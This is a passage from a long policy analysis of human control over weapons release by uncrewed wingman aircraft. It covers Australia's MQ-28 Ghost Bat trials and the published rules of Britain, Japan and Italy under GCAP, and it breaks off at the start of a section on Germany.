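Defenders of the Australian approach can reply that the law is already a firm limit, and that a rule requiring human approval to fire may give false reassurance. Deane-Peter Baker, a professor of ethics at the University of New South Wales, doubts that a human in the loop is the final answer. He told Powell in *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* that approval requires a reliable link to the weapon, and that anyone who has such a link "might just as well use a remotely piloted system". He added that nobody knows whether the person improves the outcome or just goes along with what the software suggests. In Baker's view,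 the commander or operator makes the ethical decision, and the important question is whether the weapon can carry it out faithfully.

His point about deference is stronger and applies to any wingman whose operator sees only what the software has selected. He overstates the point about the link. Flying an aircraft remotely takes a continuous connection and most of a pilot's attention, but approving a target may take only one short exchange, so an operator with an intermittent link could still direct several wingmen and authorise each attack. Baker is right, however, that nobody can approve an attack while jamming has cut the link.

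Glen Schafer, who runs a company that makes software for controlling groups of robots, told Powell that autonomous systems could record every data point and decision. Investigators could then establish why a weapon fired. Such records would strengthen the last safeguard in the chain, the review after use, but they cannot replace a decision before the attack.

Australia could keep every safeguard in the chain and add a fixed limit requiring a person to select each target. It would then lose the option of letting an MQ-28 attack after the aircraft loses its link. The government has given no sign that it wants to give up that option, and at the UN it opposes a new binding treaty.

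On 4 August 2026, a journalist asked Admiral Mark Hammond, the chief of the defence force, whether he would support an international ban on fully autonomous weapons. He replied "that's a decision for government", according to a transcript from the Australian Department of Defence (2026). The journalist then asked whether Australia would inevitably follow if its enemies took humans out of the loop. Hammond talked about strategy and the value of allies but did not say whether it would.

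## How an E-7 operator commands the MQ-28 and authorises its weapons

Australia has published no rule on who may release the MQ-28's weapons, so the aircraft's trials are the best evidence of who decides in practice. In both weapon releases reported so far, a person authorised the attack first. Someone aboard an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft authorised the missile shot of December 2025, and a Boeing operator on the ground authorised the bomb test announced a year later.

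### Why the authority may sit in a radar aircraft

The Wedgetail is a Boeing 737 airliner with a long, fixed radar on its back. Two pilots fly it, and up to ten specialists work at consoles behind them. These battle managers follow aircraft over hundreds of kilometres, work out which are hostile, direct fighters towards them and keep friendly aircraft apart.

A battle manager is in some ways better placed than a fighter pilot to command wingmen. The Wedgetail's radar covers every direction, while a fighter's mainly covers the sky ahead, so the operator may notice an airliner or a returning friendly aircraft that the pilot would miss. An operator who doubts the identity of a track can ask fighters, ships or headquarters by radio, data link or satellite. The operator also has a large screen and colleagues at the next consoles, and does not have to fly the aircraft.

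The arrangement extends an existing practice in which controllers in radar aircraft tell fighter pilots which tracks are hostile and clear the pilots to attack. A pilot can still make a last check and hold fire, but the MQ-28 has nobody aboard to do so. The operator's authorisation is therefore the last human judgment in the attack, unless someone can withdraw it before release.

Operators with a wide radar picture can still make bad judgments. In April 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, while an American E-3 radar aircraft was controlling the area. The E-3's crew had been in contact with the helicopters earlier in the flight but did not warn the fighters. The F-15 pilots had flown past the helicopters to identify them and mistook them for Iraqi ones, so the case does not support leaving the decision to pilots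 either.

The Wedgetail is also a large aircraft whose radar transmissions help an enemy find it. According to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025), the Australian defence department has suggested that the Ghost Bat could escort the E-7A and the KC-30 tanker. An operator aboard an escorted E-7A might have to authorise shots to defend their own aircraft, with little time to decide and a strong reason to approve them.

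Australia has not reserved command of the MQ-28 for the E-7 Wedgetail. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Woomera* (2025), the chief of the air force, Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, said the MQ-28 was also designed to work with the P-8 Poseidon patrol aircraft and the F-35, Super Hornet and Growler combat aircraft. He did not say which of their crews might authorise its weapons.

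### Three trials

| | June 2025 | 8 December 2025 | Announced 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Woomera, South Australia | Woomera, South Australia | Point Mugu, California |
| MQ-28s | Two in flight, one simulated | One | One |
| Operator | One person in an E-7A | A person in an E-7A | A Boeing operator at a ground station |
| Target | An airborne target | A Phoenix jet target drone | A ground target of undisclosed type |
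| Weapon | No live missile | AIM-120 missile | GBU-39/B bomb, apparently inert |
| Reported result | Successful mission | Target destroyed | Bomb released; no hit reported |

The June trial tested whether one person could direct several aircraft. Airforce Technology reported that one operator aboard the Wedgetail managed all three MQ-28s, including the simulated one, in a mission against the airborne target. Kadidal's *Ghost Bat works with Wedgetail to destroy airborne target* describes only a successful mission against the target, not the kill its headline suggests. Any destruction must have been simulated, because three months later the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, still called firing a missile the programme's "next milestone".

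The trial was part of a series testing how much of an attack software could take over. Janes reported that the series assessed autonomous behaviours for the first four steps of the air combat chain: find, fix, track and target. "Fix" means establishing where a target is, and "target" means choosing it and planning the attack. The reported scope excluded the usual last two steps, engaging the target and assessing the result. The planners were therefore interested in giving software much of the work that precedes authorisation to engage.

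The number of aircraft each operator controls matters because Australia aims to have at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, as Conroy said in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025). At that ratio, four fighters would fly with at least twelve uncrewed aircraft. If each operator controlled three, as in the June trial, twelve would take up four of the Wedgetail's ten consoles and leave fewer people for the rest of the battle. Giving each operator more aircraft would free some of those consoles but leave less time to consider each shot. The published accounts of the trial do not report how busy the operator was or whether he or she had other duties.

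### The missile shot

The December test, part of a series called Trial Kareela, added a live weapon and a crewed fighter. In Boeing's account (2025), the three aircraft took off from separate locations, and once they were airborne an operator in the E-7A took custodianship of the MQ-28. An F/A-18F Super Hornet, a two-seat fighter, joined the MQ-28 in formation to provide sensor coverage. The Super Hornet identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 then adjusted its position, "received authorization from the E-7A to engage" and fired the missile that destroyed the target.

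The MQ-28 did less on its own in the test than Boeing had led people to expect. FlightGlobal's *Boeing MQ-28A Ghost Bat destroys drone in air-to-air weapons test* describes an earlier plan in which another aircraft would point the MQ-28 towards the target, and the MQ-28 would then find, fix, track and target it by itself. According to Boeing, the Super Hornet identified and tracked the target in the actual test. The MQ-28 may have repeated some of that work with its own sensors, but the defence department did not disclose which sensors it carried. The test is therefore good evidence that the aircraft can attack using data from others, but much weaker evidence that its software can find and recognise an enemy.

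The test also showed custodianship in use. The MQ-28 flew beside a crewed fighter, but its weapons authorisation came from the E-7A crew rather than the fighter's. Boeing said the custodian had "safety and engagement oversight", which suggests that one person was responsible for both flight safety and the attack. Someone else must have been responsible during take-off, because the E-7A operator took over only in the air. Boeing did not identify that person or describe the handover.

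The handover could matter a great deal in combat, for example if a custodian authorises an attack and then passes the aircraft to another operator before it fires. The second operator would need to know that the permission exists, what it covers and how to cancel it. Pilots in two-seat aircraft avoid a similar confusion by saying aloud who has control. An air force would need an equally firm procedure for an armed wingman, including a rule on whether an authorisation survives a change of custodian. It would also need to decide whether the crew of the accompanying fighter, who may see something the custodian cannot, can stop the attack themselves or must ask the Wedgetail crew to do it.

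### Four commands

FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reported that the missile shot took four human commands. Neither Boeing's release nor the transcript of the Sydney press conference lists them. Chappell came closest, saying the operator aboard the Wedgetail had given the MQ-28 the authority to "deploy, engage and fire".

Chappell was summarising the test for journalists, so his three verbs may refer to separate commands or to a single permission. The operator also took custodianship, but that may not have been a separate command. A definitive list of commands would have to come from Boeing or the air force.

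Between commands, software flew the MQ-28, holding formation and moving the aircraft into a firing position. For a shot of this kind, the system must also work out whether the target is in range and tell the missile where the target is and how it is moving. Software on the MQ-28 presumably did this using the shared data, but Boeing has not described that step or said which aircraft, if any, updated the missile in flight.

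With only four commands to give, the operator had little to do, which helps when one person directs several aircraft. But the number of commands barely indicates how much the operator decided, because one command can cover a single drone or every enemy aircraft in an area. In the December test, people or their sensors had already singled out the target drone, so the shot fits the American definition of a semi-autonomous engagement.

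### Whether the operator approved the shot or could only stop it

Robotics Press' *Deep Signal* gives a different account of the missile shot. It claims that the aircraft carried out the whole sequence autonomously, including the engagement authorisation, and that a human could override the attack "but did not initiate the shot". That would make the MQ-28 a human-on-the-loop system at the moment of firing. If radio contact were lost, such a system would go ahead with the attack, whereas one that needs a person's permission would hold its fire.

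Robotics Press's claim is almost certainly wrong about the authorisation. Boeing, which built the aircraft, wrote that the MQ-28 received authorisation from the E-7A before it fired, and the head of the air force that ran the test with Boeing said the same in substance a day after the shot. Robotics Press is a secondary source and offers no witness or document that contradicts them. The mistake is understandable, because Boeing's release also advertised an "autonomous weapon engagement" and "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities", phrases that, read alone, could easily suggest nobody had approved the shot.

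The claim may still be partly true in a narrow sense. If the operator gave permission and software then chose when to launch, the operator did not physically start the release, which is compatible with having a human in the loop. Whether such approval amounts to real control is a separate dispute.

Boeing's statement that the MQ-28 received authorisation also does not establish that the aircraft would have been unable to fire without it. A lock in the software or the weapon circuit would be a stronger safeguard than an instruction to wait. New Atlas did report, citing Boeing, that in the bomb test the aircraft could not release its weapon until the operator authorised it, but Boeing has not explained what enforces that limit or who could remove it.

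### The bomb test

No published account of the Point Mugu test mentions a Wedgetail. Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026) reports that the authorisation came from "a Boeing operator at the Ground Control Station", so the person who approved the release apparently worked for the manufacturer, not an air force. That is unremarkable on a test range, but in war a government would want a member of its armed forces to make the decision, partly because civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack while they do so.

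Boeing has not said whether the bomb hit. It announced that the MQ-28 "successfully employed" the weapon against a designated ground target, which could mean only that the bomb released properly and flew towards the target. Newdick and Rogoway noticed that the company's video shows technicians loading an inert bomb. Engineers can still measure where an inert bomb lands, so Boeing probably knows how accurate it was and has chosen not to publish the result. A miss would matter less for the question of human control than it would to a buyer, because the authorisation came before the release either way.

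The test does show that an operator on the ground, as well as one in the air, can authorise the MQ-28's weapons. Unlike a Wedgetail, a ground station can't be shot down, and it has room for more people, including a legal adviser. But if the MQ-28 is beyond the horizon, the operator would need a satellite or another aircraft to relay the permission.

### What Boeing and Australia have not published

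No public document describes what the operator sees, which commands the operator can give and what each one permits. It is therefore unclear whether the console shows the evidence behind an identification or only a symbol marked hostile. The operator would need that evidence to question the software, and without it could do little except trust the software or refuse.

The defence department did not disclose the range of the missile shot, and Boeing has not said how the three aircraft combined their data. It is unclear which sensor's data the system would have used if two had disagreed about the target, or whether the operator would have learned of the disagreement.

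The most serious omission is lost-link behaviour, meaning what the aircraft does when it loses contact with its operator. The MQ-28 could fly home, circle until the link returned or accept a new custodian. The hardest case is a link that fails between authorisation and release, because the aircraft might release the weapon while the operator is trying to withdraw permission. A time limit on each authorisation would reduce that danger. Boeing has not said whether the MQ-28 has such a limit, or how much time passed between authorisation and release in either test.

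If an enemy knew that a jammed MQ-28 would fly home, it would have a strong reason to jam it. The air force could still confirm that a weapons authorisation expires, without disclosing the time limit.

### How much the tests prove

The December shot proved that a battle manager in one aircraft could pass an authorisation to another, and that the second could act on it by firing a real missile. This is a considerable achievement for a team that, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), went from the idea to the shot in nine months. But the aircraft was one of the Block 1 test aircraft, and one successful shot cannot show how often the system would fail. Chappell therefore went too far in calling the shot a "full combat replication test", as did Boeing in saying it established the MQ-28 as a "mature combat capable CCA".

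The decision was also easy. Everyone involved knew that the Phoenix was a target drone, and a test range is meant to keep other aircraft away. The operator did not have to tell a bomber from an airliner or choose between two uncertain tracks. Range staff are very unlikely to have allowed a live missile launch without human permission in any case, so the authorisation is weaker evidence than it seems of how Australia would use the aircraft in war. UNN's *Boeing’s unmanned fighter has learned to drop the aerial bombs* similarly notes that range conditions in the bomb test differ significantly from those in Ukraine.

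None of the three trials, as reported, combined several aircraft, a live missile and jamming of the operator's link. In June one operator had several aircraft but no live missile. The December trial included a live missile, but the operator had only one aircraft. The accounts of the trials mention no jamming. A more demanding test would give one Wedgetail operator several armed MQ-28s, mix targets with aircraft that the MQ-28s must not attack, and cut the link without warning after the operator had authorised a shot.

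## Britain, Japan and Italy: three national rules around GCAP

GCAP has no armed wingman in trials, so the only evidence on who would authorise an attack comes from documents, most of them national. Britain, Japan and Italy share a treaty, an agency and a prime contractor, but none of these appears to have produced a public rule on human control over weapons release. Britain and Japan have their own written policies. Outsiders must infer Italy's policy from its diplomacy and from a law that excludes defence.

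### What the treaty, the agency and the company govern

The partners signed their founding treaty in Tokyo on 14 December 2023. The UK government published the text as the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (2024) and reissued it in December 2024 in its Treaty Series, which is for treaties that have taken effect. The treaty creates the GCAP International Government Organisation, made up of a Steering Committee and the GCAP Agency. The committee, which has equal numbers of representatives from each country, directs the programme. The agency manages it from day to day, turning the governments' requirements into contracts, placing them with industry, coordinating the work on airworthiness and supporting exports.

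The treaty's twelve chapters deal with matters such as money, audits, immunities, new members, security, liability and disputes, and none is about using the aircraft. In the treaty, "control" means the committee's control of the programme. The absence of firing rules is unremarkable in a treaty about buying a fighter, since air forces normally take them from national laws and orders.

Two articles could still affect a national rule. Article 11 requires the agency to comply with "all regulatory requirements relevant in each Party". If one country made human approval of every target such a requirement, the agency would have to take account of it. Article 12 allows the agency to place contracts for joint requirements and, on request, for the requirements of one or two countries, so one partner could pay for a lock on weapons release that the others did not want. No partner has announced such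 a plan.

The treaty leaves many details to further arrangements between the national authorities. RUSI reported in 2024 that the three countries had agreed an initial document on what the aircraft must do. Either the arrangements or the document could cover human control, so the partners may have discussed a rule even though they haven't published one.

Edgewing designs the fighter. Joint Forces News' *Edgewing Awarded £4.6bn GCAP Contract* (2026) describes it as the prime contractor and design authority, and Großwald's *GCAP Agency Awards Edgewing a GBP 4.6 Billion Development Contract* (2026) names its owners as BAE Systems of Britain, Leonardo of Italy and JAIEC of Japan. The £4.6bn contract, which began in July 2026, pays for detailed design work and a demonstrator aircraft until the end of 2027. Edgewing has no authority to write a government's rules on weapons release, but its engineers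 can make those rules easy or hard to follow because they will shape what the pilot sees and which commands the cockpit accepts.

The partners also have a reason not to want a common rule. Marrone (2025), in *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK*, explains that GCAP rests on two principles, freedom of action and freedom of modification, which are meant to give each country full sovereignty over how it uses and alters the core aircraft. Italy cares about this partly because the American F-35 came with "black box" technology that Italian companies and officials could not open, and Japan had a similar experience of depending on the United States for its F-2. A shared limit on weapons release would reduce the freedom these countries joined GCAP to get, which probably explains the partners' silence on a common rule better than neglect does.

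Enlarging GCAP would make agreement harder still, because each new member would bring its own view of who may authorise an attack. According to Williams, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, Italy has signalled that it is open to Canada, Germany and Saudi Arabia joining.

### Wingmen outside the joint programme

The wingmen are outside the joint programme, so each country is to develop its own, along with any other "adjuncts" (the programme's word for uncrewed aircraft that accompany the fighter), according to Janes. The joint institutions therefore have the least say over the aircraft most likely to raise the question of human control.

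The separation is incomplete, because British plans for a national wingman mention using technology and expertise that the GCAP partners are developing together. The three countries could end up sharing the software pilots use to command a wingman without having a common rule on what pilots may order it to do.

### Britain: involvement that depends on the context

The British standard comes from *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy paper that the Ministry of Defence published in June 2022. It requires context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement may be real-time supervision or limits that a person sets on the weapon's operation beforehand. British policy can therefore accommodate a human in the loop, a human on the loop and delegation within set bounds.

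A minister's answer in June 2023 showed how much room this leaves. News' *UK minister* (2023) reports that the former cabinet minister Theresa Villiers asked in the House of Commons whether weapons should always be under direct human control and never operate autonomously. James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, did not agree to that. He repeated the phrase about context-appropriate involvement and said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them.

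The ministry argues, much as the United States does, that the standard should vary because the right human role depends on the weapon and the setting. The 2022 paper does, however, declare weapons unacceptable if they attack without the required human involvement. In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, members of the British branch of Stop Killer Robots welcomed as significant the government's recognition of a line that machines should not cross, but complained that the policy lacked detail.

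Their complaint is fair for wingmen. The policy does not specify how much human involvement an air battle requires. A pilot who has approved an attack on a particular enemy aircraft is clearly involved, and so is a commander who an hour earlier approved attacks on a type of aircraft within an area. The policy leaves the ministry to decide case by case whether the commander's involvement is enough.

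Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive of November 2024, sets out how the ministry should make such decisions. It turns the five ethical principles of the 2022 policy (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability) into duties for anyone who develops or uses military AI. The main organisations within defence must each appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their systems, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

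If the Royal Air Force wanted software to recognise enemy bombers for a wingman, the directive would require the developers to understand where the software was likely to fail, tell operators about those limits and establish who was responsible at each stage. These sensible requirements resemble the duties of Australia's Accountable Officers, but they do not settle whether the operator must approve each shot. The American system normally requires a senior review when a weapon can select its own targets, whereas the British system bases the level of scrutiny on a risk assessment, so it depends more on the assessors' judgment.

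The Royal Air Force's strategy for autonomous collaborative platforms, published in March 2024, is mainly about what to buy. It sorts the aircraft into three tiers: disposable ones, "attritable" ones whose loss a commander can accept, and survivable ones meant to return. The tiers reflect cost and acceptable risk of loss, so a disposable aircraft could have a stricter firing rule than a survivable one.

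The size of the fleet could still affect human control. In July 2026 an air force official told a London conference that Britain's next wingman must be good enough, cheap enough and quick enough to build that the service could have "enough of them", according to TWZ's *UK Unveils Storm Fighter Loyal Wingman Program*. Unless the number of operators grew with the fleet, the air force would come under pressure to replace approval for each attack with limits set in advance, which British policy would allow.

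### The definition that Britain declined to write

Britain's 2017 military doctrine described an autonomous system as one that could understand higher-level intent, a test so demanding that no existing weapon could meet it. In 2018 a House of Lords committee pointed out that this definition differed from those used by other governments. The Ministry of Defence later stopped using it but did not adopt another for autonomous weapons.

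The Lords returned to the subject in January 2023 with a committee on AI in weapon systems. According to a UK Parliament transcript, one witness told the committee that the government seemed to feel a "palpable, discernible awkwardness" about the term and was something of an outlier internationally. The witness also thought that Britain had made a good start and that its idea of context-appropriate involvement might be adopted more widely.

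In *Proceed with Caution*, published on 1 December 2023, the committee found that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible", and that ministers could not make meaningful policy without a working definition of autonomous weapons. It suggested one similar to the Pentagon's, based on whether a weapon needs further contact with an operator once activated. It also called for meaningful human control at every stage of a weapon's life, according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*.

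The government replied in February 2024 that caution was already part of its approach. It said it had committed to meaningful human control over weapons and was researching the most effective forms of that control. It also argued, according to Computer Weekly, that adversaries were unlikely to be as responsible. But it refused to adopt a definition. Its main reason was that campaigners tend to treat a definition as the first step towards a treaty banning some systems, which it thought would harm British defence.

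This answer is candid but does not address the committee's point. The Pentagon has had a definition since 2012, uses it to decide which weapons need senior approval, and has not had to support a ban as a result. British officials could do the same. Without a definition, weapons whose software picks the targets do not automatically receive extra scrutiny as a class.

Later in 2024 the UK government told the UN that by fully autonomous weapons it means weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. This definition makes Britain's refusal to develop such weapons nearly circular, because it rules out only weapons with less human involvement than Britain considers appropriate.

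The two definitions can differ on a wingman that has the order described earlier, to attack any bomber of a given type inside a marked area for ten minutes, and then loses its link to jamming. Under the Lords' definition, the wingman is fully autonomous because it finds and attacks its targets without further contact with an operator. Under the government's definition, it is not necessarily fully autonomous, because the commander has set limits and remains responsible, so Britain could build it without breaking its pledge.

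### British policy and aircraft in 2026

The ministry began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it thought them out of date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. On 1 June, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that British defence officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets. One official said adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

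The published policy contains no such requirement, because it lets people exercise control by setting limits beforehand. The officials may have been talking about internal orders stricter than the policy, or the report may have simplified it. If stricter orders exist, the ministry could relax them without changing what it has told parliament.

Al Carns, the armed forces minister, went further in public. He told a forum on military drones in Riga that human oversight should be normal, but that Britain also needed to be able to remove it in certain circumstances, according to Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*. He pointed out that some British missiles can already find, identify and attack a target with little human involvement for part of their flight. He may have been thinking of Brimstone, an anti-armour missile whose radar can search a designated area for vehicles.

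Carns's remarks may be compatible with the 2022 text, although they sounded like a break with policy and TecnoAndroid wrote that they weakened Britain's assurances to the UN. His example of existing missiles suggests that by "oversight" he meant only supervision during the attack, in which case a person would still have set the limits. The remarks would contradict the text if he meant weapons that nobody had limited in any way.

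The UK government's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published that summer, funds the wingmen but sets no rule for them. It allocates £300 million over four years to the wingmen, which it now calls collaborative combat aircraft, and £8.6 billion to GCAP. The government wants a demonstrator flying by 2030, aircraft that can eventually operate from carriers as well as land bases, and an autonomous capability for every combat squadron in the next decade. The plan also promises new policy frameworks on dependable AI and on the responsible use of AI. These could revise the 2024 directive and would be a natural place for a rule on wingmen.

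The same plan puts £1.8 billion into a Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect "sensors, deciders, and effectors". An effector is whatever acts on the target, such as a missile. The web is meant to give British forces more options for destroying a target once they have identified it, and to help them choose faster. The plan does not specify how much of this decision-making people will do. A fast network could give an operator better information sooner, but it could also make the operator the slowest part of a system meant to speed up decisions.

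Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises Britain's targeting plans on behalf of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence. He is right to link human control to the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. If the standard for human involvement depends on context, someone needs to check afterwards whether there was enough of it, and nobody can do that properly without a record of who was hurt.

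In July, Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, named the wingman programme Storm Fighter. He promised "guardian angel and attack dog drones" to fly with the Typhoon, the F-35 and the Tempest, the British name for the GCAP fighter. TWZ takes this to mean that the aircraft might both fight other aircraft and attack targets on the ground, though the phrase could also mean only defensive and offensive air combat. The programme has no design, contractor or timetable. Its predecessor, Project Mosquito, had a budget of only about $41 million over three years and was supposed to produce an aircraft that could shoot down enemy fighters, but the air force cancelled it in 2022.

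Boeing could bid with the MQ-28. BAE Systems, another possible bidder, already supplies that aircraft's vehicle management system and parts of its ground control station. A British version could therefore use the same equipment through which operators authorised the shots in Australia and California. Britain would not have to follow the same practice, and could either keep the operator's approval or use the equipment to send the aircraft a list of permitted targets.

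The Royal Air Force might also give the job to a fighter pilot. Janes describes a demonstration in which a BAE test pilot in a Typhoon simulator controlled several simulated wingmen using a large new cockpit display. A simulator is a good way to test how many aircraft one person can direct while flying, but it can't reproduce the fear and confusion in which a pilot would have to judge a target.

The official wording had not changed by early December 2026. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Pollard, in a parliamentary answer, again promised context-appropriate human involvement and said people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force. Britain had long argued that existing law was enough, but it had just joined the consensus at the UN talks.

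Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer, has sought more military AI from abroad. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes an August agreement with Ukraine that lets Britain train its systems on battlefield data, and a September partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. The article urges the government to make testing mandatory and be more open about how it deploys AI. Data from Ukraine may well help software recognise a Russian vehicle but is less likely to help it recognise aircraft over the North Atlantic, so tests for one setting should not count as tests for the other.

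### Japan: a refusal and a review before development

Japan has said for years that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its May 2024 paper for the UN Secretary-General says that weapons require meaningful human involvement and that people must be responsible for their use under international humanitarian law. The paper also argues that autonomous functions can reduce human error and save labour, which matters to armed forces that struggle to recruit.

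The defence ministry took a similar position at home in its July 2024 basic policy on the use of AI. The policy treats AI as support for human judgment and lists target detection and identification among the ministry's priority uses for it. Japan is therefore willing to give software a large role in the early steps of an attack.

So far this resembles the British position and has the same weakness, because "fully autonomous" again means without meaningful human involvement, and "meaningful" is as open to interpretation as "context-appropriate". Japan went further in June 2025, when the defence minister, Gen Nakatani, announced guidelines on the responsible use of AI in the research and development of defence equipment. Under the guidelines, a project has to pass a three-step review before work goes ahead.

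1. Classification. Officials decide whether the equipment is high-risk or low-risk, according to how far the AI's output affects the use of destructive force. A missile that identifies targets by itself would be high-risk. Low-risk projects get lighter checks.
2. Legal and policy review. For high-risk equipment, officials ask whether it could comply with international and domestic law, and whether people could be appropriately involved in its operation. The ministry will not develop equipment that would be a fully autonomous lethal weapon.
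3. Technical review. Reviewers examine whether the design makes human responsibility clear, whether operators can understand and control the system, and whether its developers have dealt with bias, reliability, safety and the means to check its results.

A Japanese wingman that recognised enemy aircraft and proposed them to a pilot as targets would almost certainly be classed as high-risk. It could pass if the pilot had enough information to reject a proposal and the aircraft could not attack without the pilot's approval. A wingman designed to find and attack targets on its own, with nobody able to limit or stop it, ought to fail at the second step.

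A wingman that chooses among bombers of a permitted type after its link fails is again the harder, in-between case. The reviewers would have to decide whether setting the type, area and time amounts to appropriate involvement. The guidelines set no fixed test for this, so much will depend on the first few decisions. Japan could make its rule far clearer by publishing those decisions.

The review's main strength is that it takes place before development, when refusing a weapon costs little. By the time a weapon is ready for service, a government has spent a great deal of money on it and has a strong incentive to approve it. The American directive also has an early review, but its purpose is to determine whether an autonomous weapon meets the conditions for approval, whereas the Japanese one also rules out some weapons entirely.

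The guidelines' main limit is that they cover only research and development. They do not tell a commander when to delegate an attack, and on their face they do not cover an aircraft that Japan buys ready-made. This could matter soon, because Japan has not settled where its wingmen will come from. The defence ministry is researching uncrewed aircraft to support its fighters, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries has exhibited concepts for them. Marrone mentions funding for research on networks that link crewed and uncrewed aircraft in combat. In December 2023, Japan and the United States agreed to jointly study AI for uncrewed aircraft that would fly with Japan's next fighter.

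If Japan instead bought an American wingman, as RUSI thought possible, neither country's development rules would fully cover it in Japanese service. The Pentagon's directive applies to American forces, and the Japanese guidelines apply to Japanese development. Japan would still have to review the wingman under Article 36, which also covers weapons a state acquires. But the test in that review is whether the law would prohibit the weapon, so the ministry could find a wingman lawful even if its own guidelines would have ruled it out. Japan could most simply fix this by putting imported aircraft through the same three steps.

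### Italy: a diplomatic position without a published directive

Italy's rule is the hardest of the three to state because its defence ministry does not appear to have published anything comparable to the British directive or the Japanese guidelines, or any rule on wingmen. The clearest statements come from its diplomats at the UN, who say that people must keep control over decisions to use lethal force. Italy supports the two-tier approach, under which states would ban systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate others.

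Read alone, the sentence about decisions to use lethal force might require a person to decide on every attack, which would be stricter than anything Britain or Japan has promised. The proposed ban is much narrower. It covers only weapons completely outside human control, so it would not cover a wingman that attacks within limits set by a commander. Italian diplomats have to find words that many countries can accept, so their statements are a poor guide to what an Italian squadron would be allowed to do.

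Italy's parliament has legislated on AI but not on human control over weapons release. Law 132 of September 2025, the country's first general AI law, requires judges to decide cases themselves and leaves the final decision on treatment to doctors. It excludes the armed forces' national defence activities, though these must still respect constitutional rights.

The exclusion has reasonable grounds. The European Union's AI Act also leaves out military uses, and a law written for hospitals and courts would be poorly suited to a fighter squadron. The exclusion does not authorise autonomous weapons, but Italy's parliament would have to pass another law to create a statutory rule on weapons release.

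The politics of GCAP have given Italy little reason to publish a position on who may authorise a wingman's attack. Marrone finds minimal opposition to the programme there, whereas the F-35 was bitterly contested, and attributes this partly to the absence of the United States. The defence minister, Guido Crosetto, made equal partnership his priority. These issues concern who builds the aircraft and who owns the technology, and a government can settle them without publishing a position on weapons release.

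Marrone judged in 2025 that Italy lagged behind in uncrewed combat aircraft and that GCAP's adjuncts might help it catch up. Leonardo has since taken another route by working with the Turkish drone maker Baykar. At the Farnborough air show in July 2026, the two companies presented a trial called K-SWARM, in which the pilot of an M-346, a light Italian jet, controlled two of Baykar's Kızılelma uncrewed fighters. According to FW MAG's *Farnborough Air Show 2026 a win for GCAP… and for drones* (2026), the pilot gave only high-level commands, and the two uncrewed aircraft kept formation by themselves as the M-346 manoeuvred.

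That is an advance in flying together, but FW MAG's account describes no weapons release. It shows that Leonardo is building control of wingmen into the cockpit, whereas the MQ-28's missile shot relied on a radar aircraft. The M-346's two crew members could divide a task between them, but the GCAP fighter is planned with only one pilot, who would have to do it alone.

A Turkish airframe would also complicate the Italian weapons review. If Baykar wrote the software that identified targets, Italian lawyers and engineers would need the company's test results to judge whether the aircraft could distinguish a military target from a civilian one. Italy insisted on open technology in GCAP after its experience with the F-35, and it has at least as strong a reason to insist on it for an armed uncrewed aircraft.

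### The three rules compared

None of the three countries has published a rule that a person must approve every shot. Japan's policy is the firmest, because a named review can stop a weapon before development begins. Britain's gives the most detail on managing a project, but it leaves the required human role to be decided case by case. The table covers only published positions, and any of the three may have stricter secret orders.

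| | Britain | Japan | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources | 2022 AI policy; 2024 directive on dependable AI | 2024 UN paper; 2025 guidelines on research and development | Statements at the UN; no published defence directive found |
| Forbids | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement | Development of fully autonomous lethal weapons without meaningful human involvement | No specific national ban found; supports an international ban on systems completely outside human control |
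| Permits | Approval of each attack, supervision, or limits set in advance | Autonomous functions, including target identification, if the equipment passes the reviews | Autonomous functions under human control, with no published test of how much control is enough |
| Leaves to commanders | The form of involvement in a given operation, within the law and their orders | Use in combat, which the development guidelines do not regulate | Almost everything about weapons release, within the law and their orders |
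| Wingman | Storm Fighter, with no design or contractor yet | National research, joint AI research with the United States, and possibly an American aircraft | No national choice announced; Leonardo is testing Baykar's Kızılelma |

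## Germany: political opposition to lethal autonomy and its effect on armed drones

Germany's parties have disagreed about armed drones for more than a decade. In December 2020 the Social Democrats (SPD) stopped their own coalition from arming a drone, even though a person would have flown it and fired its missiles. Germany's written commitments, however, reject only weapons completely outside human control, which is much narrower than a ban on wingmen choosing their own targets. No public document appears to have excluded any function from the remote carriers planned for FCAS.

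### The opponents' case

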